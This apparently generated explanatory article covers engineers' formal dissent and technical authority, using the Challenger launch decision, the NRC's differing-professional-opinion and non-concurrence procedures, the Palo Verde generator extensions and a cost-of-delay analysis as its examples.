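# Formal Dissent and Technical Authority in Nuclear Regulation, Naval Reactors and AI Companies

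## Why engineers' dissent needs protection, and the ways of protecting it

Formal dissent is a disagreement that an organisation's rules require its managers to record, consider and answer. Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements and to grant or refuse exceptions to them, held by people who are not responsible for cost or schedule. Organisations that build, operate or regulate dangerous machinery use both to make it harder for a manager under pressure to ignore engineers who see a hazard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US Navy and the space agency NASA each have a version, and some companies that train the most capable AI models have begun to set up dissent channels.

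### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol built each booster in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the burning gas inside. Rising pressure at ignition pushed the metal parts of the joint slightly apart, so a ring had to shift and seal the gap within a fraction of a second. NASA classed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that it had no backup and that the crew and vehicle could be lost if it failed.

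Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold could delay them. His testimony is in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the main inquiry into the loss. Bench tests had satisfied him that the rings kept contact for the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, but he no longer thought a seal highly probable from 170 to 330 milliseconds. Cold hardens the rubber (he compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge) and thickens the grease around it. A cold ring would therefore move later, perhaps too late, and by then the second ring might not seal either.

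Boisjoly also had physical evidence from the coldest flight so far, in January 1985. When he inspected the boosters afterwards, he saw jet-black grease between the two O-rings, over an arc of 80 degrees on one booster and 110 degrees on the other. Hot gas had got past the first ring. In a later account, *Telecon Meeting*, he wrote that the memory of that inspection drove him all day. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F on that flight and, based on this evidence, recommended against launching with O-rings any colder.

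Someone on the call pointed out that a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, had also shown soot past the first ring, which weakened the engineers' argument. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not; he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October. NASA officials said afterwards that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

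Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, presented the recommendation, and Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program there, backed it. Two officials at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, argued strongly against it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, replied that NASA had already accepted flying with what amounted to a single seal and that nothing in the charts changed this. He also objected to inventing a temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

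Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president for Thiokol's Utah operations, opened it by saying that managers would have to decide. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the grease, but both stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. The managers' argument for launching was that a ring had sealed in tests even with 0.125 inches cut out of it, about three times the worst erosion on record, and that a second ring was in position if the first failed. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

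At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, who headed Marshall's shuttle projects office, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. No one spoke. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### Why the objection stopped where it did

Mulloy and Reinartz worked at Level III of NASA's launch hierarchy, the projects, below Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager (Level II), and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight (Level I). Around 11:30 that night they telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but Mulloy did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He later told the Rogers Commission that the launch needed no waiver (formal permission to depart from a technical requirement) because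 no launch commit criterion (a listed condition for launching) covered joint temperature, and that Level III had resolved the issue. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take it higher, although his own deputy had urged him to alert Aldrich. In his testimony he called the handling of the concern "orderly and normal".

Aldrich testified that, under program requirements, the projects had to bring critical problems forward. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that Reinartz "may have violated" NASA's policy on flight readiness reviews by not reporting the teleconference to Moore. But in practice the duty to report depended on whether the Level III managers still thought the problem was critical, and they had just persuaded themselves that it was not. The Rogers Commission found that a 1983 revision had also removed the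 projects' general duty to report flight safety problems to Level II. No rule required managers to pass on an engineer's objection when they disagreed with it.

It is unclear whether passing the engineers' objections up to senior managers would have stopped the Challenger launch. The launch director said that NASA would not have launched had he known of the 53°F recommendation, and Marshall's director, William Lucas, said that he would have objected had he known how nearly unanimous the engineers were. Both said this after seven people had died, when such statements are easy to make. The House Committee on Science and Technology doubted that communication was the root of the trouble and blamed several years of poor technical decisions. The joint's history had reached every level of shuttle management, including in a detailed briefing at headquarters, and nobody had proposed grounding the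 fleet. That is a serious reason not to expect too much of dissent procedures. Still, a contractor's refusal twelve hours before launch is harder to ignore than a defect managers already know about and tolerate, and Hardy had said he would respect a refusal.

The general problem is that the same person is responsible for meeting a deadline and for judging whether a technical concern is serious enough to miss it. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". But someone has to be able to overrule an engineer, and Boisjoly himself testified that he would never take away management's right to listen to an engineer and then decide.

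Objectors can also be wrong, or at least warn of harm that does not occur. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure him of a safe flight because of ice on the launch tower. Aldrich asked his own engineers, who had calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle, and he went ahead. The Rogers Commission thought the decision questionable but found that ice played no part in the accident. Two contractors had therefore raised alarms within a day of each other, and neither could quantify or prove the danger. A manager could not tell from the form of the objections which one to heed.

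### Four protections

Protecting dissent may mean a right to speak, a right to independent review, a power to refuse, or legal protection for someone who goes outside the organisation. These protections serve different purposes and leave different decisions to the manager.

A right to speak obliges managers to hear an objection and, in its stronger forms, to write it down, but they can then decide as before. Thiokol's engineers had most of this right. Hardy testified that nobody on the line was restrained from making a point, and Boisjoly agreed that he had had his say. But they lacked an audience beyond their own managers. Thiokol muted its line during the caucus, so the NASA officials never heard Thompson and Boisjoly argue against the reversal. To object when Reinartz asked for disagreement afterwards, an engineer would have had to contradict his own vice presidents in front of their customer.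 Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, did not confront management that evening. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said ten years later that he should have done more.

A right to independent review goes further by requiring somebody outside the dissenter's chain of command to examine the argument and answer it. The dissenter gets a second technical opinion and a lasting record. The reviewers usually only advise, so the manager or another official still makes the decision. The NRC's differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure gives staff this right when they challenge a position the agency has already adopted.

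Review has two weak points, both evident at NASA in 1986. The first is independence, which depends on who supervises the reviewers. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall charge of safety, had a staff of twenty, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality and another a tenth. The second weak point is time. Unless the review also stops the work, a sound answer may come after the launch.

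A power to refuse does stop the work, because someone other than the project manager must consent before the project departs from a requirement. A manager who cannot get that consent has to change the plan, wait, or appeal to an official senior to both. The person with the power to refuse must therefore be separate from the project. In July 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint on the booster joints after a flight on which the first O-ring in a nozzle joint apparently never sealed. Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. NASA separated project management from the power to waive requirements only after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

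A refusal also has to be binding. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign the recommendation to launch, so Kilminster signed it in Utah. But a binding refusal does harm when the person refusing is mistaken. Mulloy fairly described the delay an unfounded limit would cause when he remarked that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April, though the remark sounds callous now.

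Legal protection after going outside, or whistleblower protection, covers an employee who takes a concern to a regulator, a legislature, an inquiry or the press. It gives the employee a remedy against reprisal for raising the concern. It leaves the technical decision wholly with the manager and typically applies after that decision has been made. McDonald and Boisjoly told the inquiry what had happened on the night of 27 January. Thiokol then gave new jobs to engineers who had opposed the launch, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. William Rogers, the inquiry's chairman, told Kilminster that the engineers deserved promotion. A law against reprisal might have helped McDonald and Boisjoly, but it would not have protected the crew.

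### Three kinds of dispute

How much any of these protections can achieve depends on what the two sides disagree about. Three questions were tangled together on the teleconference.

One was the factual question of whether cold slows the O-ring enough to let gas through. More tests could have answered it, and an independent reviewer could at least have judged how much the existing data showed. Mulloy had two tests at 30°F in which a ring sealed in time, but the engineers had run them in a scaled test device, not a real joint.

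Another disagreement was about which rule applied. Reinartz understood that the booster was qualified (tested and approved) from 40°F to 90°F. McDonald asked how NASA could then accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so large a mass of propellant insulates itself and would hardly cool in several hours at 100 below zero. Someone with authority needed to say what the specification meant, which more O-ring tests could not have settled.

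The participants were also disputing a rule, the burden of proof, though nobody on the call said so. Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that on this night he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, could not do it, and realized only days later that the burden had been reversed. Under the usual rule, the thin data that defeated Boisjoly's case would have been a reason to delay the launch.

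The remaining question was how much risk to accept. Even if everyone had agreed that the evidence was inconclusive and that no limit formally applied, they could still have disagreed about flying 27 degrees below all previous experience. Engineers have no special claim to decide that, and an accountable official may reasonably do so, but the official needs to know that this is the question. Mason and Lund remembered the managers' final review as a calm discussion of engineering facts, in which the remaining differences called for judgement and therefore for a management decision. But whether a cold ring seals is still an engineering question when the data are poor, and the decision for management is whether to fly without knowing the answer.

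NASA had no agreed measure for that choice either, and no set limit on risk that an objector could show had been exceeded. Its chief engineer told the House Committee on Science and Technology that the agency generally preferred engineering judgement to estimates of probability. The committee found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a booster was to fail.

### The NRC and the licensing basis

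The NRC is the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants in the United States. The president appoints and the Senate confirms its five commissioners, who set policy and issue regulations. An executive director for operations leads the staff, who review applications, inspect plants and write the safety evaluations behind licensing decisions. The companies that run the plants hold the licences. NRC managers have review deadlines to meet, and an idle plant costs its owner money every day.

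A plant's licensing basis is the set of requirements and commitments it must meet under its licence. It includes the regulations that apply to the plant, the conditions in the licence, any exemptions, and the company's written commitments to the NRC. It differs from plant to plant because the NRC and its predecessor licensed plants over decades while the rules changed. An NRC engineer may therefore show that a hazard is greater than anyone assumed when the plant was licensed, and a manager may accept the calculation but reply that the plant meets its licensing basis. The remaining question is whether the agency should tolerate the risk or demand more than the licence does.

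## How the NRC handles a differing professional opinion

An NRC engineer who loses such an argument can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of colleagues then examines the case and advises a senior manager, who must issue a written decision, and the engineer can appeal once. Management Directive 10.159, *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (NRC, 2023), set out these rules, which applied until March 2026. The agency then introduced a revision intended to shorten each case, according to *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026).

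### From open door to formal opinion

In 1976 the NRC announced an Open Door Policy to let employees take concerns past their immediate supervisors. The differing professional opinion (DPO) policy followed in 1980, according to the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1990). The agency had first issued a draft for comment, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*. In the draft, it promised to hear employees' dissenting opinions and protect those employees from retaliation, and it let individual offices write their own procedures.

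NRC records of a 1986 case show how a review could work under that first version. Someone objected to the options in a paper being sent to the commissioners on how the agency should review the Department of Energy's environmental study of a nuclear waste repository. The executive legal director asked the Office of the General Counsel, which was already due to review the paper, to examine the objection too. The general counsel's office agreed to do so, a job later given to panels, and sent its report to the legal director and the commissioners.

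A 1987 review found the procedure rigid, slow and heavy on paperwork. The NRC responded in 1988 by adding an informal first step, the "differing professional view". An employee now filed a view with their own office or region, and could file an opinion with the executive director for operations or the commissioners only after getting an unsatisfactory answer. The 1990 review found that managers had misapplied the procedure by convening panels without a member endorsed by the dissenter, treating a view as an opinion, and sending a result to the dissenter's supervisor instead of the dissenter. The reviewers recommended that, as far as possible, nobody who had helped form the disputed position should take part in judging it.

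The next criticism came in 2000, when an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found missed deadlines and no system for tracking cases. In March 2001 the executive director appointed five managers and a union officer to review the whole program again, and the NRC (2002) published their findings as *Review of the NRC's Differing Professional Views and Opinions Program*.

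The reviewers read all 47 case files (39 views and 8 opinions) that the agency had handled since 1994, and interviewed managers, dissenters and panel members. They found no official responsible for the whole program, so employees had nobody outside their own chain of command to ask about it. The informal step often took as long and produced as much paper as the formal one, so a persistent dissenter in effect went through a formal process twice. The agency often missed its guideline of 49 calendar days for deciding a view because offices were slow to hand cases over, panel members put other work first, and the issues multiplied during the review.

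The 2002 reviewers proposed a single program manager to screen submissions, track cases and advise staff. They wanted to abolish the differing professional view and keep one formal review, followed by a written appeal to the executive director or the commissioners. They proposed a limit of 120 calendar days, with rare exceptions. The 2023 directive kept the program manager, the single review and the appeal, but allowed more time.

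A consultant to the same review surveyed about twenty other federal agencies and found their procedures less formal than the NRC's. One agency gave staff a telephone hotline, and another relied on ordinary internal deliberation to bring out disagreements. According to the reviewers, the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex, had modelled its DPO procedure on the NRC's two-step process, which they were about to recommend abandoning. Because the Department copied the NRC's design, its procedure gives little independent evidence of whether that design is good.

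### Choosing a channel

Suppose an engineer thinks that a draft NRC safety evaluation understates the flood hazard at a plant. The engineer cannot file a differing professional opinion about the draft, because the 2023 rules covered only established positions, meaning those the agency had already adopted in a signed and dated document in its official records. The procedure for drafts is non-concurrence. Before the NRC issues a document, the staff responsible for its content sign to show that they agree with their part of it, which the agency calls concurrence. Management Directive 10.158, *NRC Non-Concurrence Process* (NRC, 2020), set out how an employee could refuse to concur and have the refusal considered.

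Only a draft's author, anyone listed to concur, and staff assigned to contribute to it or review it had a right to use this process. Others could ask management for permission. The objector wrote down their reasons and proposed alternatives, and their supervisor commented. A coordinator then gathered views, and the signing official's direct manager approved the response. No independent panel took part. The official normally had to wait for that response before signing, but could then issue the document over the objection. After that, the objector could raise the same concern as a DPO.

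Non-concurrence takes less effort than a DPO and comes at a better time, since a draft is easier to change than an adopted position. Its weakness is that the managers producing the document also judge the objection. The DPO procedure brings in people from outside that line of management, but only after the agency has adopted a position and would have to admit a mistake to change it.

The Open Door Policy covers much more, allowing any employee to raise any work-related concern with any supervisor or manager, whether or not it involves a document. The NRC's 2015 revision, *Open Door Policy*, describes it as a complement to the two formal procedures. The engineer could use it to warn a senior manager about the flood calculation in an afternoon, without filling in a form, but it provides no panel or appeal.

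If the engineer believes that a manager suppressed the flood data or punished someone for raising it, the Inspector General can investigate that as misconduct or reprisal, and the DPO program had to refuse it. A DPO is the right route if the engineer believes only that the manager misread the data. These cases can be hard to tell apart, because a technical error that a manager will not discuss can look like concealment. Employees who filed a DPO kept the right to take safety concerns to the Inspector General, the Office of Special Counsel (the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints) or Congress.

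### From submission to decision

The NRC expected a dissenter to talk first, either to their own managers or to those responsible for the disputed position. These conversations had no time limit and needed no written record. An employee could skip them only in extenuating circumstances, and had to explain them.

The written submission went to the differing views program manager. The submitter had to:

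- summarise the agency's position and identify the document that established it;
- explain the differing view, its safety significance, the consequences if the agency did not adopt it, and the alternatives;
- rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low;
- affirm that informal discussions had taken place and name the people involved;
- state what expertise a reviewer would need, and list possible panel members in order of preference or decline to name any.

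An employee could ask a manager to submit the opinion on their behalf and keep their name confidential, but the program did not accept anonymous submissions. Supervisors had to give employees work time to prepare a case and could not hold a DPO against anyone in a performance appraisal. The NRC also forbade reprisal by managers or colleagues, though surveys have found that some staff expect it anyway.

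The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the program, then screened the submission. They checked that it concerned an established position within the NRC's mission and did not belong in another process, such as a grievance. They could consult a "Tiger Team" drawn from a list of specialists across the agency. If they refused the case, they had to give reasons and suggest other routes. An employee refused entry to the non-concurrence process could appeal to the enforcement director, but the DPO rules provided no such appeal, perhaps because that director had already helped make the decision.

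The next step, called rapid resolution, was optional. The program manager usually brought the submitter together with the decision-maker, the official who would rule on the case, to see whether they could agree on a remedy. If they agreed and the submitter withdrew the opinion, the case closed. Otherwise it went forward. A quick agreement may fix the problem months sooner, but it leaves less for others to learn from. The NRC kept the file of a withdrawn case for internal use only and did not post it with the others on the program's internal website.

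The program manager set up the panel together with the enforcement director, the decision-maker and the submitter. It normally had three members, one of them from the submitter's list if there was one. The chair had to be a senior executive or senior technical adviser, normally from outside the office handling the case. Neither the submitter's immediate supervisor nor that supervisor's boss could chair the panel, and nobody with authority over the submitter was supposed to sit on it. The NRC also excluded people who had worked on the disputed position or had a conflict of interest, but only "to the extent possible". In a small specialism, the people who understand a problem may also have written the agency's answer to it. Any departure from these criteria needed the executive director's approval.

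The panel first met the submitter and wrote a summary of issues, a short statement of what was in dispute, which it sent to the submitter for agreement. If the submitter did not reply within ten business days, the panel could proceed on its own understanding of the issues. The agreed summary set the scope of the review, and adding an issue later required the consent of both the enforcement director and the decision-maker. This addressed a 2002 complaint from panel members that cases grew while they were trying to finish them. It also meant that a dissenter who discovered a related problem halfway through might have to start a new case.

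Panel members could examine records, interview staff and ask for help from other offices or outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories. They could also consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing body of independent experts. They were not supposed to let the submitter's qualifications or motives influence them. They then reported their conclusions and recommendations to the decision-maker, with a copy to the submitter.

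The decision-maker was normally the director of the headquarters office or the administrator of the region that had produced the disputed document. They read the report, consulted anyone who might help, and were encouraged but not required to meet the submitter. They then wrote to the submitter with a ruling, the reasons for it and any follow-up work.

The NRC set a time goal for each step.

| Step | Who acts | Goal (business days) |
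| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | Program manager and enforcement director | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | Program manager, submitter and decision-maker | 10 |
| Setting up the panel | Program manager, enforcement director, decision-maker and submitter | 10 |
| Review and report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Decision-maker | 30 |
| **Total** | | **135** |

The time goals added up to 27 working weeks, or about 189 calendar days, well beyond the 120-day maximum the 2002 reviewers had wanted. The enforcement director could extend the total. The NRC wanted flexibility so that difficult cases would not get a hurried review, and managers had told the 2002 reviewers that 49 days was unrealistic. But one dissenter had told them that taking more than 60 days sends a message that the issue does not matter.

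A dissatisfied employee then had 15 business days to appeal. Contractors could file a DPO but could not appeal. The appeal had to concentrate on technical flaws in the decision and stay within the original issues. The executive director decided appeals from offices that reported to that position, and the commissioners decided the rest. The NRC aimed to decide appeals within 77 business days, with 5 for screening, 10 for the original decision-maker to write a reply and 60 for the ruling. No listed step accounts for the other two days. A submitter who took the full 15 days to appeal could wait 227 business days, almost eleven months, for a final answer even if everyone met their goals. If a submitter reported an immediate danger, the program manager had to alert senior managers as soon as the case came in.

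### What management kept for itself

The decision-maker could reject the panel's report even if it was unanimous. There is a good argument for this, because three people assembled for one case, and confined to a summary of issues, do not have to weigh the problem against the office's other work or answer for the result. As at Thiokol in 1986, part of the dispute may also be about how much risk to accept, on which engineers have no special authority. But where the dispute is about engineering, the panel may well understand it better than the manager who overrules it. As a safeguard, the NRC required the manager to explain the ruling in enough detail for an independent reader to follow, and kept the panel's report on file with it.

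Letting the head of the office whose position was in dispute make the decision is harder to defend. One early critic, whose comment on a draft of the procedure survives in NRC files, saw the appearance of a conflict of interest, because the office director could be the person whose unresponsiveness had provoked the dissent and could also decide whether it had been resolved. The practical defense is that this official knows the subject and can order the document changed, while anyone else who ruled on the dissent would still need the office's cooperation. The arrangement also keeps routine disagreements from going to the executive director.

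The conflict went beyond the ruling because the same official also had a say in who sat on the panel and whether it could consider new issues, and could send its report back for an addendum. In July 2023 the NRC began letting office directors and regional administrators delegate the decision to their deputies. That may help if the director personally approved the disputed document, but the deputy still works for the director.

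Appeals went outside the office concerned, to an executive director who supervised the office directors. The executive director received the papers from the first round, the submitter's appeal and the decision-maker's reply, and could consult anyone, including the original panel, but did not have to order a second technical review. The 2002 reviewers thought a second panel would only duplicate the first. Only 8 of the 47 cases they read, over roughly seven years, were at that second stage, so dropping the second panel saved the agency about one panel review a year. It also meant that a dissenter who believed the first panel had made a technical mistake lost the right to have new experts look for it.

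The program also refused issues that it had already considered, unless the submitter had significant new information. Without this rule, one determined employee could keep colleagues busy on the same question indefinitely, and every panel takes specialists away from other safety work. But an earlier panel may have been wrong, and a dissenter may have a better argument without having any new facts. The program manager and the enforcement director decided what counted as new and significant, perhaps with advice from the Tiger Team. The NRC promised only "reasonable efforts" to keep people who had worked on the disputed position off that team.

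An employee who lost a DPO still had to carry out the decision. Otherwise, any employee could have stopped their assigned work by objecting to it. This meant that an engineer might have to help apply a safety finding they believed to be false. The non-concurrence rules made a small concession for drafts. Employees could ask to have their names removed from the list of people concurring, so that they did not appear to agree with the document, but they still had to do their assigned work on it.

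When a case closed, the submitter could ask the NRC to release the file and to remove their name from the public version. The decision-maker had the last word on which parts to publish, consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. Before the 2002 review, the NRC routinely put the releasable parts of formal opinions in its public reading room. The reviewers wanted to end this because they feared it would discourage staff from dissenting. Some files also contain security or commercial information that the agency has to protect.

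Those reasons justify letting a submitter keep a case private, but they are weaker when the submitter wants publication and the manager whose decision is being criticized does not. Anyone could still request a file under the Freedom of Information Act, but they would first have to know it existed, and the NRC left summaries of non-public cases out of its public weekly report.

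## When dissent may delay a decision

A non-concurrence can delay an NRC decision, but a differing professional opinion (DPO) is filed after the decision has been made, and the decision normally stays in force during the review.

The NRC's 2020 directive on non-concurrence set no time limit for answering an objection. The answer normally had to fit the draft's due date, but the official signing the draft was supposed to postpone that date if a proper answer needed longer, and managers could not hold the objector responsible for the delay. Once the document was issued, whether dissent delayed the work depended on a manager's judgement. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, senior managers were to act on a differing professional opinion (DPO) that seemed to reveal an immediate danger, but otherwise the work continued.

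Whether delay is the cautious choice depends on the decision. If a plant's owner wants permission to do something risky, an objection that delays approval keeps the public safer for the time being, because the owner can't go ahead without permission. But if the draft is an order to build a higher flood wall, the same objection leaves the plant without that protection for longer.

### A broken generator at Palo Verde

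On 15 December 2016, an emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona broke apart during a test. Each reactor has two of these generators, which start automatically to power safety equipment if the grid fails. The licence allowed Unit 3 to run for 10 days with one of them out of service. The repair would take much longer, so the owner, Arizona Public Service, asked the NRC to extend the limit to 21 days and then to 62.

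| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15 December 2016 | Generator fails |
| 21 December | Owner asks for 21 days |
| 23 December | NRC approves 21 days; first DPO filed |
| 30 December | Owner asks for 62 days |
| 4 January 2017 | NRC approves 62 days |
| 9 January | Second DPO filed |
| About 10 February | Reactor has two generators again |
| 5 June | DPO panel reports |
| 28 June | NRC rules on the DPOs |

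*Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (Lewis, 2016), a note to the commissioners' assistants, gave the staff's reasons for the first extension. The owner was bringing in three portable diesel generators, and the plant also had two full-capacity generators for a total blackout. The owner had promised to put off optional maintenance on the surviving diesel and on the unit's power lines. The staff concluded that running the reactor under these conditions would not endanger the public.

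Troy Pruett filed both DPOs. He directed the division in the NRC's Texas regional office that oversaw the inspectors stationed at Palo Verde. Someone later mailed the documents to Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, who published extracts in *Nuclear Leaks* (2017) while the NRC was still considering the case. Pruett worried that a pipe might break and drain water from the reactor while the grid was down and the surviving generator had also failed. The broken generator would normally have powered its share of the safety equipment within 40 seconds. Workers had to start the backups by hand, which Pruett thought would take at least 20 minutes. That might be soon enough if the water had to boil away, but a pipe break would leave much less time.

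Lochbaum accused the NRC of assuming that no pipe would break, but the NRC wrote in its second approval that the grid and the other generator would still be available if one did. The licence already let the reactor run for 10 days without full protection against Pruett's combination of failures, so the two sides were arguing about how much longer was acceptable.

In a similar case eighteen months earlier, NRC staff had raised Pruett's question before deciding. The owner of the DC Cook plant in Michigan had asked in May 2015 to run a reactor for up to 65 days with one generator. The staff asked how the plant would cope with a pipe break, a grid failure and the loss of the remaining generator all at once. The owner withdrew the request, shut the reactor down on 1 June and restarted it 58 days later. Randazzo (2017) reported in the Arizona Republic that Palo Verde Unit 3 ran throughout its 57-day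 repair. Waiting at Palo Verde would therefore have meant losing about two months of a reactor's output.

The panel that reviewed Pruett's DPOs had four members, one of them from his list. A majority, but not all, thought the NRC had been right to approve the extensions. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) summarises the panel's 18 observations from a critic's point of view. The panel could find no difference between the DC Cook and Palo Verde requests. Under NRC guidance, the staff were not to consider extensions beyond 14 days, and the panel thought they should have explained why they departed from it. Contrary to the guidance, the owner assumed in its risk calculation that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance. The staff had not independently checked the owner's risk evaluation before the first approval. They also had not properly documented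 how they weighed the chance that the same fault would disable the surviving generator. Only the second approval required the owner to shut down if workers discovered such a fault.

Lochbaum could not understand how the panel could make these observations and still side with management. The panel may have done so because most of the observations concern how the staff reasoned and what they wrote down, and a badly documented decision can still be correct. But Pruett had also argued that the approvals departed from the agency's own guidance and practice, and the panel's observations mostly support him on that point.

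Inspectors arrived on 6 February to investigate the breakdown. The NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017) traces it to a fatigue crack, probably caused by damage left from a failure in 1986. The owner had found no sign of a shared fault in the plant's other five diesel generators, and the inspectors reported no violations. These findings were reassuring, but they came a month after the second approval, when the repair was nearly finished, and they did not settle how long a reactor should run on one generator.

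The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation ruled on 28 June, 187 days after Pruett filed the first DPO and more than four months after the repair. Both extensions had been one-time permissions, so even if the director had agreed with Pruett about everything, he could only have corrected the record, changed the guidance and told staff not to treat the approvals as a precedent. The panel suggested changes of this kind, namely clearer guidance on long equipment outages, perhaps with an absolute maximum, and a review of lessons learned after any unusual approval. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the approval contradicted four other NRC decisions, two of them about Palo Verde, and asked the inspector general to investigate.

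A non-concurrence would have come in time to affect the decision, but completing it would have taken too long. The 10 days allowed by the licence ran out on 25 December, four days after the owner's first request, and the NRC has historically taken an average of 59 business days, about twelve weeks, to complete a non-concurrence. Waiting that long would have amounted to refusing the request, since the reactor would have had to shut down on 25 December and the repair would have ended before the review did.

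### How long is it worth waiting?

A manager can compare the cost of waiting with the loss that a review might prevent. Waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × H > c × d

where p is the chance that the dissenter is right, q is the chance that a review will show it if so, H is the loss avoided by changing the decision, c is the cost of each day's delay and d is the number of days.

Suppose the manager thinks the dissenter has a 5% chance of being right and the review a 50% chance of showing it. If the loss avoided is $1 billion, the expected benefit of the review is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $25 million. If each day of delay costs $1 million, the manager should be willing to wait up to 25 days. These figures are invented, but they show that it can be sensible to wait more than three weeks for a colleague who is probably wrong. At the same odds and daily cost, however, a delay of 189 calendar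 days, the NRC's old goal for a DPO, would be worthwhile only if the loss avoided were more than about $7.6 billion.

The loss H is easy to overstate, because going ahead with a risky plan usually causes no accident. H is the cost of an accident multiplied by how much the plan raises the chance of one. When the Palo Verde generator failed, an NRC analyst roughly estimated that the fault had raised the chance of core damage by 3.7 in a million. The estimate covered the 30 days before the breakdown and assumed that the same fault could strike the other generator, so it is only a rough guide to the risk during the repair. If an accident would cost $500 billion, H is about $1.9 million, which would not pay for two days' delay even if the dissenter were certain to be right.

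On those figures, the managers were right not to wait. But H is the loss if the dissenter is right, and calculating it from the agency's existing estimate assumes that the dissenter is wrong. Pruett thought the NRC had left out a type of accident. If the true risk was a hundred times the NRC's estimate, H would be $185 million, and a delay of several weeks might have been justified.

A shorter review costs less, but it may also lower q, because reviewers need time to read the case, get data from the plant's owner and perhaps run their own calculation. In the table below, the chance of detecting a real problem rises quickly after the first few days and then levels off. The other figures are unchanged, so p × H is still $50 million.

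| Length of review | q | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 5% | $2.5 million | $5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 15 days | 40% | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| 25 days | 50% | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| 40 days | 55% | $27.5 million | $40 million | −$12.5 million |

Cutting this review from 25 days to 15 is an improvement. Cutting it again to 5 saves another $10 million in delay but gives up $17.5 million in expected protection, which makes a 5-day review worse than no review. The NRC does not know the shape of this curve, and it surely differs from one dispute to another. A disagreement over the wording of a rule may take an afternoon to settle, while one over a computer model may take weeks to produce any new information.

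When the dissent comes after the decision, the plant keeps running during the review, so each extra day takes up only the reviewers' time. But the loss that the review can still prevent shrinks as the hazard passes. For a permanent change to a licence it hardly shrinks at all, and a ruling six months later may still be valuable. For a repair that lasts 57 days, a six-month review ends too late to prevent any loss.

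### The 2026 revision

Congress asked the NRC to make a similar comparison in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear technology. Section 507 gave the agency a year to report on how it could make its inspections and oversight more efficient. Among other things, the NRC had to assess changes to its dissent procedures that would keep the procedures' effects on decisions and schedules "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". Congress left the design of any new procedure to the agency. In May 2025 a presidential order to reform the NRC added to the pressure.

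The NRC's July 2025 report to Congress, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, contained a plan for faster reviews of dissent. Staff would first try informal discussion and the Open Door Policy. If that failed, an analysis tool would help rate the issue as low, medium or high in significance. The NRC would record low-rated issues and close them without further action, and pass high-rated ones to other procedures, such as its process for urgent safety problems. Only medium-rated issues would get a further review within the dissent program. The plan also abolished appeals.

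In March 2026 the NRC introduced the revised program with tighter targets, as Nuclear News reported.

| Procedure | Before | July 2025 plan | March 2026 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11–15 business days |
| DPO | Goal of 135 business days | 30 days | 11–21 business days |

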